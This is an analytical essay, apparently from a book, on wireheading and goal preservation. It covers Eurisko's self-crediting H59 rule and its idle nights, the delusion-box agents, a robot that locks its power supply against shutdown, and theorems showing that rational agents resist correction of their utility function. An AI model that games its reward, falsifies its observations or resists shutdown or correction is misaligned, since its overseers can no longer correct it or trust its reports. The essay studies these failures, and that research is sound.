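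Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored every concept as a unit, a kind of form with labelled slots. One slot held the concept's worth, a number from 0 to 1000. In a war game, the unit for an energy gun started with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make these guns useless.

Heuristics were units too, each with its own worth, so a heuristic for changing concepts could also change other heuristics. Lenat also stored the program's main loop as units. The loop picked a topic, then a task, then a heuristic to apply, and then reviewed the results. He wanted Eurisko to be able to improve all of this, including the parts that decided what counted as a good result.

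Many of the changes made things worse, but Eurisko could often correct them. In one run it altered a successful heuristic to require only one of several conditions instead of all of them. The altered rule was supposed to be relevant much more often, but it wasn't. Eurisko deleted it and wrote new rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko could correct this mistake because the altered rule did badly by the program's own measures, but a rule that corrupted those measures would look like a success.

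Eurisko was also good at finding loopholes. Its best-known achievement was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left enough people to run the ship. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat did not mind these loopholes, because he wanted to win a game, not to learn about real warfare. But he did not want Eurisko to find loopholes in his code for judging heuristics, which was also a set of rules.

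### The night it did nothing

Lenat used to leave Eurisko running overnight. In a statement that Yampolskiy quotes, Lenat says he often found the program "dead" the next morning. During the night it had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko met its new standard by doing nothing until morning.

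Even when the two aims have equal value, the new standard favours idleness only in a program that makes a lot of mistakes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a program earns 100 points for a night with a discovery and 100 for a night without errors. If it works, it has a 50 per cent chance of a discovery and a 10 per cent chance of avoiding errors, so it can expect 60 points. If it does nothing, it is certain to earn 100. But if it could avoid errors on 60 per cent of its working nights, it could expect 110 points and would do better to work. Eurisko made no such calculation, but it probably made enough mistakes for the standard to favour idleness. In elementary mathematics, it spent about a quarter of its time generating concepts that Lenat called awful.

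If the story is accurate, it closely matches the argument that an agent's subgoals become pointless once its goal is hacked. Looking for examples, comparing concepts and simulating battles had been useful because they led to discoveries. Under the new standard, they mostly created opportunities for error. Even staying switched on had lost its use. The thesis that nearly all agents share the goal of survival assumes that they still have something to do. A program whose standard is best met by inaction has no use for more time, energy or computing power, unless somebody is likely to put it back to work. A more capable program might have tried to stop Lenat from doing so in the morning, but nothing in the story suggests that Eurisko did.

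### The rule that took the credit

The other incident concerns H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created. Its worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not see what made it so valuable. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

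The table below is an illustration with invented data. In it, a rule's worth is the average worth of the conjectures that carry its name. Rules 1 and 2 each make one good conjecture and one poor one, and H59 puts its name on only the good ones.

| Conjecture | Worth | Rule that made it | Names on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Rule 1 | Rule 1, H59 |
| B | 800 | Rule 2 | Rule 2, H59 |
| C | 300 | Rule 1 | Rule 1 |
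| D | 200 | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |

Rule 1 has an average of 600 and Rule 2 an average of 500. H59 has an average of 850, although it has never made a conjecture. It averages higher than the rules that make conjectures because its name never appears on a failure.

This might also lower the worth of the other rules. If the program divided the worth of each conjecture equally among the rules named on it, Rule 1 would fall to 375 and Rule 2 to 300, while H59 would still lead with 425. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred rules with a higher worth, so a false rating could put a useless rule ahead of useful ones. Lenat doesn't report that this happened, or that discoveries became less frequent while H59 was active.

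H59 gained counterfeit utility, somewhat as an employee might by signing colleagues' reports. Eurisko as a whole gained none, because H59 did not change what counted as a good conjecture or make any conjecture look better than it was. Yampolskiy recognises this difference and calls H59 a more localised case.

The difference also helps explain why the program kept running. Eurisko could avoid errors without discovering anything, but H59 got credit only if other rules kept making discoveries. Omohundro called H59 a parasite, and parasites usually need a living host. If a rule like H59 could plan ahead, it would have a reason to keep the other rules productive, and perhaps to help them. So whether tampering makes an agent idle depends partly on whether the reward still requires the original work to get done.

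### Tampering without a plan

Eurisko produced new rules by varying old ones, tried them out and favoured those with a high worth. One of these rules, H59, wrote its own name beside good conjectures, so the scoring system gave it a high worth without H59 needing to understand what it was doing. Johnson mentions other mutant rules that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly, trapping the program in an endless loop.

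Eurisko is not much like either of the two Spanish students, because both know what the password to the grade book would do for them. Eurisko did not foresee the effects of a new standard and then choose it, so we can learn little from the case about what an agent with that foresight would do. The case does show that a fairly simple program can corrupt its own standards without foresight, early in its development.

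Lenat describes another bug, which Yampolskiy leaves out. During one experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. Lenat attributed this to luck. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent will check changes against its present goals. Eurisko did not, so it could lose its standards as easily as it had acquired them.

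### Lenat's repair

Lenat found it hard to stop rules like H59 because they had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Yampolskiy describes this as separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could change, and treats it as an early example of an inaccessible reward function.

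Protecting only the formula would not have stopped H59. In the invented table, the formula calculates every average correctly, but some of the names it uses are false, so Lenat would also have had to control how rules entered names on the record. He doesn't list what the protected code contained.

The repair meant giving up part of the original plan, because Eurisko could no longer improve the protected code, even if Lenat had written it badly. This may have been a small loss, since Lenat writes that the program's attempts to modify its own control code had "always resulted in bugs". Changes elsewhere occasionally helped. Eurisko was written in the programming language Lisp, which has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower test for whether they have the same value. The program found that trying the fast test first might save time. To Lenat's surprise it did, because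 of a small bug in his version of Lisp. But when Eurisko went through its own code replacing the slow test with the fast one, most of the replacements introduced errors. Lenat doesn't compare the program's performance before and after the repair, so the effect of the lost flexibility is unknown.

Lenat also supervised the program, reviewing its results after every 12 hours or so of machine time. He removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked, which made him part of Eurisko's reward process. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller victory and the program 40. His daily checks limited how long a bad standard could last, but they also make it hard to know what Eurisko would have become if he had left it alone for a month.

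### How far to trust the record

The story of H59 has a good source, since Lenat published it in a scientific journal while he was still working on the program. Accounts differ on what H59 signed. In Lenat's it was new conjectures, in Johnson's the concepts with the highest worth, and in Omohundro's, which Yampolskiy quotes, highly rated rules. All three describe the same trick, but their agreement adds little evidence because they all seem to go back to Lenat.

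The story of the idle nights is less well sourced. Yampolskiy credits the quotation to a 1983 work by Lenat, but it does not appear in Lenat's long paper on Eurisko from that year, which describes H59. It sounds like a remark from an interview and may well be genuine. Lenat does confirm in the paper that he left the program running all night and checked it each morning. Still, although this is the better example of a machine losing its subgoals, it is weak evidence because the quotation has no clear origin.

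Other people did see Eurisko's results. The Traveller victories took place in public, and *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes using the program to design electronic devices. This is evidence that Eurisko existed and produced interesting designs, but it doesn't confirm either incident.

For decades nobody could check the program, because Lenat did not release the source code. In an online discussion, *lets reimplement eurisko*, one participant suspected a "mechanical turk", a machine that secretly relies on a person. Another had found no paper that describes Eurisko as precisely as Lenat's thesis describes AM. Lenat was open about his large share in the results, which answers the charge of secrecy but doesn't show how much the program could do by itself.

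The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a search for file names from Lenat's thesis led to an archive of old Stanford computer files. A password had protected Lenat's files while he was alive, and he had told people who asked that he hadn't kept a copy. A programmer known as seveno4 then got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and explains in *EURISKO* how to start it in Medley Interlisp, a version of Lisp that works on modern computers.

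The instructions don't cover either incident, and nobody appears to have reported reproducing one. Doing so may be hard. The files come from Lenat's Stanford account, but he ran the Traveller simulations for about 1,300 hours on Xerox machines, so the recovered version may not be the one he used there. He also deleted and rewarded rules by hand as the program developed. A researcher could still let the program's rules modify the protected code, run many copies without human help, and count how many go idle and how many produce a rule like H59. A complete log of even one idle night would be better evidence than the quotation.

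## The delusion box, a device that feeds an agent false observations

Eurisko gradually adopted bad standards without foreseeing their effects. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered the opposite case, an agent that foresees everything it can. They imagined giving this agent a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the world and can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. The agent programs the box itself, so if the box deceives it, the agent has chosen to be deceived.

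### An agent without intellectual limits

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Each program takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations, and AIXI discards any program whose output differs from what it has seen so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a ten-bit program counts eight times as much as a thirteen-bit one. AIXI then uses the remaining programs to forecast the results of each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward.

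No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general method for telling which ones finish. Ring and Orseau accepted this because only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy. Their results therefore describe what an agent would choose if no calculation were too hard for it, and a weaker agent might never notice the delusion box.

In the formal version, the agent takes an action a at each step and receives an observation o. The list of all its actions and observations so far is its history, h. A utility function u gives each history a number, and a horizon function w sets how much each future step counts. The agent also has a prior, ρ, which is the probability it assigned to each possible history before it started. To value an action, it averages over the observations that might follow:

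value of a after h = sum over every o of ρ(o, given h and a) × value of the longer history

The value of a history is its utility, multiplied by w, plus the value of the best next action. The agent repeats this ordinary expected utility calculation for every step it looks ahead. The history contains only the agent's actions and observations, so the world affects the agent's utility only through its observations.

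With a delusion box, every action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action on the world. The world responds with a true observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The agent can therefore falsify what it sees and act on the world in the same step. At first, the program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored long enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

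### Four agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility, u(h) | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each worth half as much as the one before | Yes |
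| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so an improbable history scores higher | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward at every step. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot that plans ten hours ahead might average 0.7 points an hour by cleaning, out of a maximum of 1. It would receive 7 points by cleaning but 10 by using the box, regardless of how clean the floor is.

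If the robot isn't sure the box exists, and trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing, it should commit to the box once it is more than 70 per cent confident. It would do better to try the box for an hour and return to cleaning if nothing happens. This earns 10 points if the box works and 6.3 points, from nine hours of cleaning, if it doesn't. Trying the box therefore beats the 7 points from ten hours of cleaning once the robot thinks the box at least 19 per cent likely. Ring and Orseau give a more cautious bound because they allow for honest work earning the maximum reward in a world without a box. They conclude that the agent uses the box at the latest when its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average honest reward, or about 77 per cent for this robot. Increasing the reward for honest work raises the bound, but if that reward is below the maximum, the robot will still use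 the box once it is certain the box exists.

For the goal-seeking agent, the value of success halves with each step it takes. Reaching the goal honestly in four steps is worth 1/16 to it now, while seeing the box display success after one step is worth 1/2. It will therefore use the box if it thinks the box is more than 12.5 per cent likely to exist. If it could reach the real goal as quickly as the box could fake it, it would have no reason to cheat.

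The prediction-seeking agent keeps making wrong predictions in a complicated world, so it programs the box to produce something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts that perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent does best when its observations rule out as many of its hypotheses about the world as possible, and it can learn nothing about the world from output that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently, but their argument doesn't rule out occasional use. The argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

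They called their claims "statements" and supported them with "arguments", because not all of the claims have full proofs. The claim about reinforcement learning was not entirely new. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so wouldn't do what its users were trying to train it to do.

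Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It can also still observe the world, because it has to falsify only the reward part of each observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world.

They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a machine with general intelligence. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected that this agent's utility function is too specialised, since people will want machines for many different jobs. The agent may also be unsafe, because valuing surprise gives it a reason to experiment on anything it can't yet predict, including people.

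### Agents that can lose their code

So far, nothing can harm the agents, so they lose nothing by receiving false observations. A companion paper by Orseau and Ring, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), had let agents change their own code. This made them mortal in the sense that they could damage themselves too badly to keep pursuing their utility. In the delusion paper, Ring and Orseau went further and put the agent's code inside the world, where other things can rewrite it too.

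Ring and Orseau also defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. It has little use for the box, because it needs true information about threats. It can also become too cautious. They describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it lives in such a world, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

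The paper's main result is that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case in which the agent's code can be either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the box to show a reward of 0. While the original code runs, the agent uses the box to show itself a reward of 1. Maximising reward is therefore the same as keeping the original code intact.

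The cleaning robot shows how this changes an agent's subgoals. Suppose somebody may switch it off for good. Without precautions it can expect to run for 8 of its 10 hours, but if it spends 3 hours fitting a lock to its power supply, it will run for all 10. A robot without the box scores 0.7 for each hour of cleaning and can't clean while it fits the lock. It therefore scores 5.6 over 8 hours of cleaning if it skips the lock and 4.9 over 7 hours if it fits it, so it skips the lock. A robot with the box scores 8 without the lock and 10 with it, because the box keeps adding to its score while it works on the lock. Cleaning no longer has any value to this robot, while protecting itself is worth more than before and no longer lowers its score.

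This is what a far-sighted rat would do with Olds's pedal, and it contradicts the idea that a hacked machine would sit still. But it requires an agent that looks far enough ahead to see the threat and understands that its hardware is part of the world, which AIXI in its usual form doesn't represent. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that an agent unaware that something could alter its computer or memory may take very large risks.

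The last condition is that the agent must lose its reward if it loses its code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment, credited to Ring and Orseau, in which an agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything but one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. Survival is still only a subgoal for the reinforcement-learning agent, which gives up survival when somebody offers it the reward without it. An agent that wrongly believes the offer and accepts ends up with almost nothing and cannot correct the mistake.

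The other agents are in a harder position. The prediction-seeking agent must blind itself to the world to gain from the box, so it can't see threats to its code. If it looks at the world, it makes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent may first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. If that is too difficult, it may pursue the real goal instead, though it may prefer the box if the real goal is dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it must be intelligent to learn, but it must keep exploring the world as well. It is therefore the only one of the four whose interest in the world remains much as its designers intended.

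### Yampolskiy's summary of the results

Yampolskiy reports these findings in three short points. The first two, which he credits to the companion paper, are that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will modify their code under pressure from the environment, and that the survival agent "definitely" won't modify itself. The second is nearly true by definition, but "definitely" is too strong for the survival agent as Ring and Orseau define it in the delusion paper. That agent counts the steps at which its code is intact, so it should accept one step of altered code if refusing would make it lose ten steps with its code intact.

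Yampolskiy's third point is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box "to modify its code". This is wrong, because the box changes the agent's observations, not its code or utility function. In the rest of the paper's argument, the agent tries hard to keep its code unchanged. A few paragraphs later, Yampolskiy correctly describes the box as a way for an agent to change its own sensory inputs.

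He also leaves out both results in Ring and Orseau's abstract, that the reinforcement-learning agent comes to resemble a survival agent and that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as expected. His summary lists the knowledge-seeking agent among those that give in to pressure and does not mention that it resists the box. The first result matters more for instrumental goals, because it would have given some formal support to his own scenario of a machine that kills to protect its reward.

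### Scoring the world instead of the picture

Hibbard replies to the delusion box with an example about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy, based on his mental model of the house rather than on anything he is observing. Watching a film that evening will change what he sees but not his opinion of the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe. Yampolskiy counts films, books and television as human delusion boxes, but on Hibbard's account they aren't if the viewer knows they are make-believe.

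A model-based utility function works in the same way. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history, then scores the state of the world according to that model. Usually it can't be certain of the state, so it averages over the possibilities. If all that matters is whether a floor is clean, the formula is:

u(h) = P(clean, given h) × u(clean) + P(dirty, given h) × u(dirty)

Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, so that the robot's utility equals the probability that the floor is clean. The robot has tried the box before and knows that the box's program determines the picture. If it cleans, its model gives a 90 per cent chance of a clean floor, so the plan scores 0.9. If it programs the box to show a spotless floor, its history will contain both the picture and the action that produced it. The box would show the same picture if the floor were dirty, so the picture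 is no evidence that the floor is clean. The chance of a clean floor stays at, say, 10 per cent, and the plan scores 0.1.

This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard explains that the utility functions of their self-deluding agents depend only on observations, while a model-based utility function also depends on actions. Tampering with observations is an action, so an agent whose utility function ignores actions can't account for having corrupted its own observations.

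The box can even harm an agent of this kind. Suppose that one of two rooms gets dirty each hour, at random, and the robot has time to clean only one. If it looks first, it always picks the right room. If the box shows it two clean rooms, it has to guess and is right half the time. Hibbard notes that this reason to keep looking exists only if the world is partly random. If the rooms got dirty in strict alternation, a robot that had learned the pattern would never need to look again and would have no reason to prefer the box off.

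A model-based agent keeps the subgoals that serve its task, including dangerous ones such as protecting itself and acquiring computing power. Hibbard prefers to call these "unintended instrumental actions", because they come from the agent's utility function and its predictions of what each action will do, not from a separate drive. He argues that a utility function that rises with people's health and well-being won't motivate actions that reduce them, which would make safety depend entirely on getting the function right.

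### Errors in the model

Hibbard acknowledges that he supports his claim with two simple examples and no general proof. He also needs the agent to have learned a good model before it starts to act on its real goal, so his design has a training period in which a different utility function rewards the agent for learning. Somebody has to decide when that period ends.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends relying on the model by arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of gross errors. The robot would choose the box only if it thought the device was more than 89 per cent likely to clean the floor as well as show it clean, and it would have to be badly wrong to think that. But a capable agent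 compares an enormous number of plans, and the plan it ranks highest is likely to be one that its model overrates. Small errors in obscure parts of the model may therefore be enough to cause wireheading.

Basing utility on the state of the world also isn't enough, because the box is part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a function of the world's state can directly reward self-delusion, for instance by giving the top score to any state in which the displayed reward stays at 1. The designer has to write a function that depends on the floor and not on the display.

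Another weakness appears when an agent's utility depends on what people want. In his follow-up paper, Hibbard considers an agent that scores the future by using a model of each person to predict how satisfied that person would be. Such an agent would have a reason to make people easier to satisfy. He proposes that it should judge the future by the values people have now, and count only people who are alive now so that it gains nothing by creating contented new ones. The agent would then know the true state of the world and have no reason to alter people's opinions of it, but only if its model of their present values is accurate.

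### When the picture of the world changes

A model-based utility function must refer to things in the agent's model, and the designer can't know in advance what that model will contain. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions and images of a person, which it can match to something in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He concedes that the method can't work for a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

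Even a good match may not last. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything definite. This happens because the agent has learned something true, without anyone tampering with it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

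He proposes translating the goal by finding a map between the old model and the new one. A good map should let the agent convert a state from either model to the other, predict the result of an action there, convert back and get nearly the same answer as in the original model. The two models should also predict similar observations. His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then finds that there are five. The best map from ten runs of a simple search program sensibly told the agent to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor.

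That goal was easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached an end. The published map treats the new middle position as about half the old second position and half the old third. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would now assign full value to the second position and about half value to the middle one, although its original goal gave no position partial value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

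AIXI avoids this problem because it values its reward signal, which stays the same however its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. A goal defined by observations keeps its meaning after any scientific discovery, but it gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box. Defining the goal by the state of the world removes that reason, but a discovery may then leave the goal without a clear meaning.

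In de Blanc's account, the agent must settle the translation before it can plan for its goal again. Until then, most of its specific subgoals have no clear value. The temperature controller can't decide whether to open a valve without a definition of the right temperature. It could still have reason to save energy and keep itself running, since both would help under almost any translation it might adopt.

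## The chess machine and the pill offered to Gandhi

A discovery in physics can leave an agent's goal without a clear meaning, though the agent didn't choose this. An agent that can rewrite its own program can also change its goal deliberately. The majority opinion, which Yampolskiy doubted, is that a capable agent of this kind would leave its goal alone.

### The present goal judges the change

Omohundro's example is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. It keeps a count of its wins in memory, so the easiest way to hack itself would be to increase the count without playing. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro argues that the machine would first predict that, with this habit, it would spend its time adding to the counter and win fewer games. The machine therefore rejects the change and "will work hard to prevent it".

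Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine expects to win 600 of its next 1,000 games. With the new habit it would have time for only 500 games and would win 300 of them, but the counter would show a million. Let U_now be the number of games won, which is what the machine values today, and U_later the number on the counter, which it would value after the change. It calculates:

value of a change = sum over every outcome of P(outcome, given the change) × U_now(outcome)

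The change lowers this value from 600 to 300. It would be worth a million under U_later, but the machine does not use U_later to decide. Omohundro adds the condition that the machine's model of the world must represent games of chess and winning correctly. A machine that mistook the number on the counter for the number of games won would choose to increase it.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument about a person. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would probably kill some after taking it. He might be glad afterwards that he took the pill, but he has to decide while he still opposes killing. Yudkowsky calls the general claim a "folk theorem", meaning a result that people in a field accept without a definitive published proof, and restricts it to ordinary circumstances. LessWrong's *Preference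 stability* applies it to a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The machine would keep that goal and build only successors that share it.

Yampolskiy quotes two further versions. Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher, considers an agent that assigns utility to its whole history of actions and observations. The agent could rewrite its utility function or plant false memories for its future self, but it chooses actions by its present utility function, and neither action is likely to score well by that function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Schmidhuber makes goal preservation a rule of the design, while Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect it to follow from how a rational agent makes decisions.

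### Three agents with access to their own code

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this reasoning into theorems. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next policy instead of its next utility function. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before. If γ is 0.9, the maximum total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, which an agent reaches by getting 1 at every step forever.

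Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and they define three ways of doing this. Below, h′ is the history after the next action and observation.

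Hedonistic value = expected [u_next(h′) + γ × value of h′ if the present policy continues]

Ignorant value = expected [u_now(h′) + γ × value of h′ if the present policy continues]

Realistic value = expected [u_now(h′) + γ × value of h′ if the new policy takes over]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but wrongly assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts how it will act after modifying itself.

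Suppose each step is one game and a win is worth 1. The agent wins 60 per cent of its games, so its expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. If it types the command, it will play the current game normally. After that, every move will score the same, so it will play carelessly and win 5 per cent of its games. Its expected total by its original standards is then 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.05.

| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of typing the command | Choice |
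|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Refuses |

The first theorem is that no policy is better for a hedonistic agent than one that always sets its utility to 1, since this gives it the maximum total. The second is that an ignorant agent is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same. Such an agent may therefore seriously harm itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

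Everitt and colleagues' third theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function. Every action includes a choice of the next policy. Suppose the agent chose a policy that would act badly after even one possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so this choice would lower its expected total utility, and keeping the old policy would be better. An agent following the best policy therefore never chooses such a successor. The next policy is also optimal by the original function, so the same argument applies to every later choice.

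Everitt and colleagues concede that part of this is "nearly tautological", because a realistic agent scores well on its original utility function simply by maximising it. The theorem improves on Hibbard's result, which showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, but nothing makes them choose it. The new theorem covers every optimal policy and allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves in much the same way.

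If the goal stays the same, the chess machine's subgoals keep their value. A library of opening moves is valuable for the wins it adds, and every later version of the machine will value those wins equally. Omohundro later used a chess robot to introduce the drives for resources, and a realistic agent has no reason to lose those either. Refusing the command is also instrumental behaviour, since the machine does it to win. The machine may have to take other instrumental steps, such as guarding its code against anyone else who knows about the bug.

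This creates a problem if the designers wrote the wrong utility function, because a realistic agent will resist correction. Everitt and colleagues describe two more cases in which goal preservation is unwelcome. Designers might want an agent to learn its values by updating its utility function, but a realistic agent would want to rewrite itself to stop the updates. Designers might also make an agent try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs about the world. Random actions usually lower its expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

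### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what every available change would do to it and can always find the best action. It also assumes that the agent's choice of utility function affects the world only through the agent's later actions. This second assumption fails if a rival can read the agent's code and offers better terms to a machine with a different goal. Changing its utility function might then be the agent's best option, even as judged by its present one.

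Everitt and colleagues consider only changes the agent makes to itself, so the theorem does not apply when an outsider reprograms the machine. It also covers only the situations the agent gets into, so a successor could contain terrible instructions for a situation that its own behaviour will never bring about.

The theorem also does not rule out tampering with the information that the utility function receives. The chess agent's original utility is the reward that arrives through the interface. A realistic agent won't replace that function, but it may reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent similarly keeps its code intact but falsifies its reward.

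A realistic agent can therefore resemble either of the two Spanish students. The student who wants high marks would refuse a pill that made him content to fail, because he would then get worse marks, but he would still use the password to the grade book. Omohundro's machine leaves its counter alone because its goal is to win games. If its goal were a high number on the counter, the same reasoning would lead it to protect that goal and change the number.

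### One error in a hundred

Yampolskiy mainly objects that no real agent could reason as well as the argument requires. A single quantum event may affect the rest of the universe, so an agent can't work out every consequence of a change and can at best be right most of the time. He imagines a machine that judges changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, which he considers superhuman. On average, one decision in 100 will be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. A superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions a second, so he expects it to make unsafe changes as soon as someone turns it on.

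If the errors are independent, the chance of making none in n decisions is 0.99 to the power n. This is about 90 per cent after 10 decisions, 37 per cent after 100 and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

But these figures count every error as an unsafe change. Suppose the machine considers a million possible changes, of which 1,000 would corrupt its goal and the rest are safe. If it misjudges 1 per cent of each kind, it makes 10,000 errors. In 9,990 of them it refuses a safe change, which may leave it slower or less capable than it could have been but doesn't corrupt its goal. In the other 10 it accepts a harmful change. On these assumptions the machine has a 99.9 per cent chance of still having its original goal after 100 decisions, compared with Yampolskiy's 37 per cent.

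That doesn't make the machine safe for long. Its chance of refusing all 1,000 harmful changes is still only 0.004 per cent, and after about 69,000 changes it has an even chance of having accepted a harmful one. A machine making a trillion decisions a second would reach that number in less than a ten-millionth of a second if every decision were about a change to itself, but nearly all of them would be about things like chess moves and the use of memory. Yampolskiy gives no reason to think that a machine would reconsider its utility function a trillion times a second, and one that expects to gain nothing by changing its goal has little reason to consider it. The danger comes mainly from ordinary improvements that affect the goal by accident.

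The two kinds of error also don't have to be equally common. The machine could require a change to pass two independent checks. It would then accept one harmful change in 10,000, or an average of 0.1 of the 1,000, but it would refuse about 20,000 safe changes. Schmidhuber's machine is even stricter, because it refuses any change it can't prove to be useful. Both methods can fail if the machine has a false belief about its own hardware. A change that passes one check because of that belief will probably pass the other, and a proof that uses the belief as a premise won't establish that the change is useful.

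Yampolskiy also objects that Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas an agent that finds a pill in real life does not. But Gandhi doesn't need to know, since he can refuse any pill he doesn't understand. *Preference stability* makes a similar point about less advanced machines. They may not know of a way to improve themselves that would keep their goals, but they would want one if it existed.

An agent that refuses every change to itself misses useful upgrades. Because goal preservation is only a subgoal, a rational agent may knowingly risk its goal when the expected gain is large enough. Suppose an upgrade would increase the chess machine's wins by a tenth but has a 5 per cent chance of destroying its interest in chess. A machine that wins 60 games in 100 can expect to win 0.95 × 66, or 62.7, with the upgrade, so it accepts. After five such upgrades, there is a 23 per cent chance that it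 has given up chess, although the five together raise its expected wins, calculated from the start, to about 75. The machine judged each upgrade correctly by the utility function it had at the time.

A machine that has accepted a harmful change to its utility function will probably not undo the change, because it now evaluates further changes by the new function. The effect on its other behaviour depends on what changed. If the chess machine now gives draws a little value, it still needs its opening moves and its electricity, but if it no longer values chess at all, it has no use for the openings.

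### Small errors that grow

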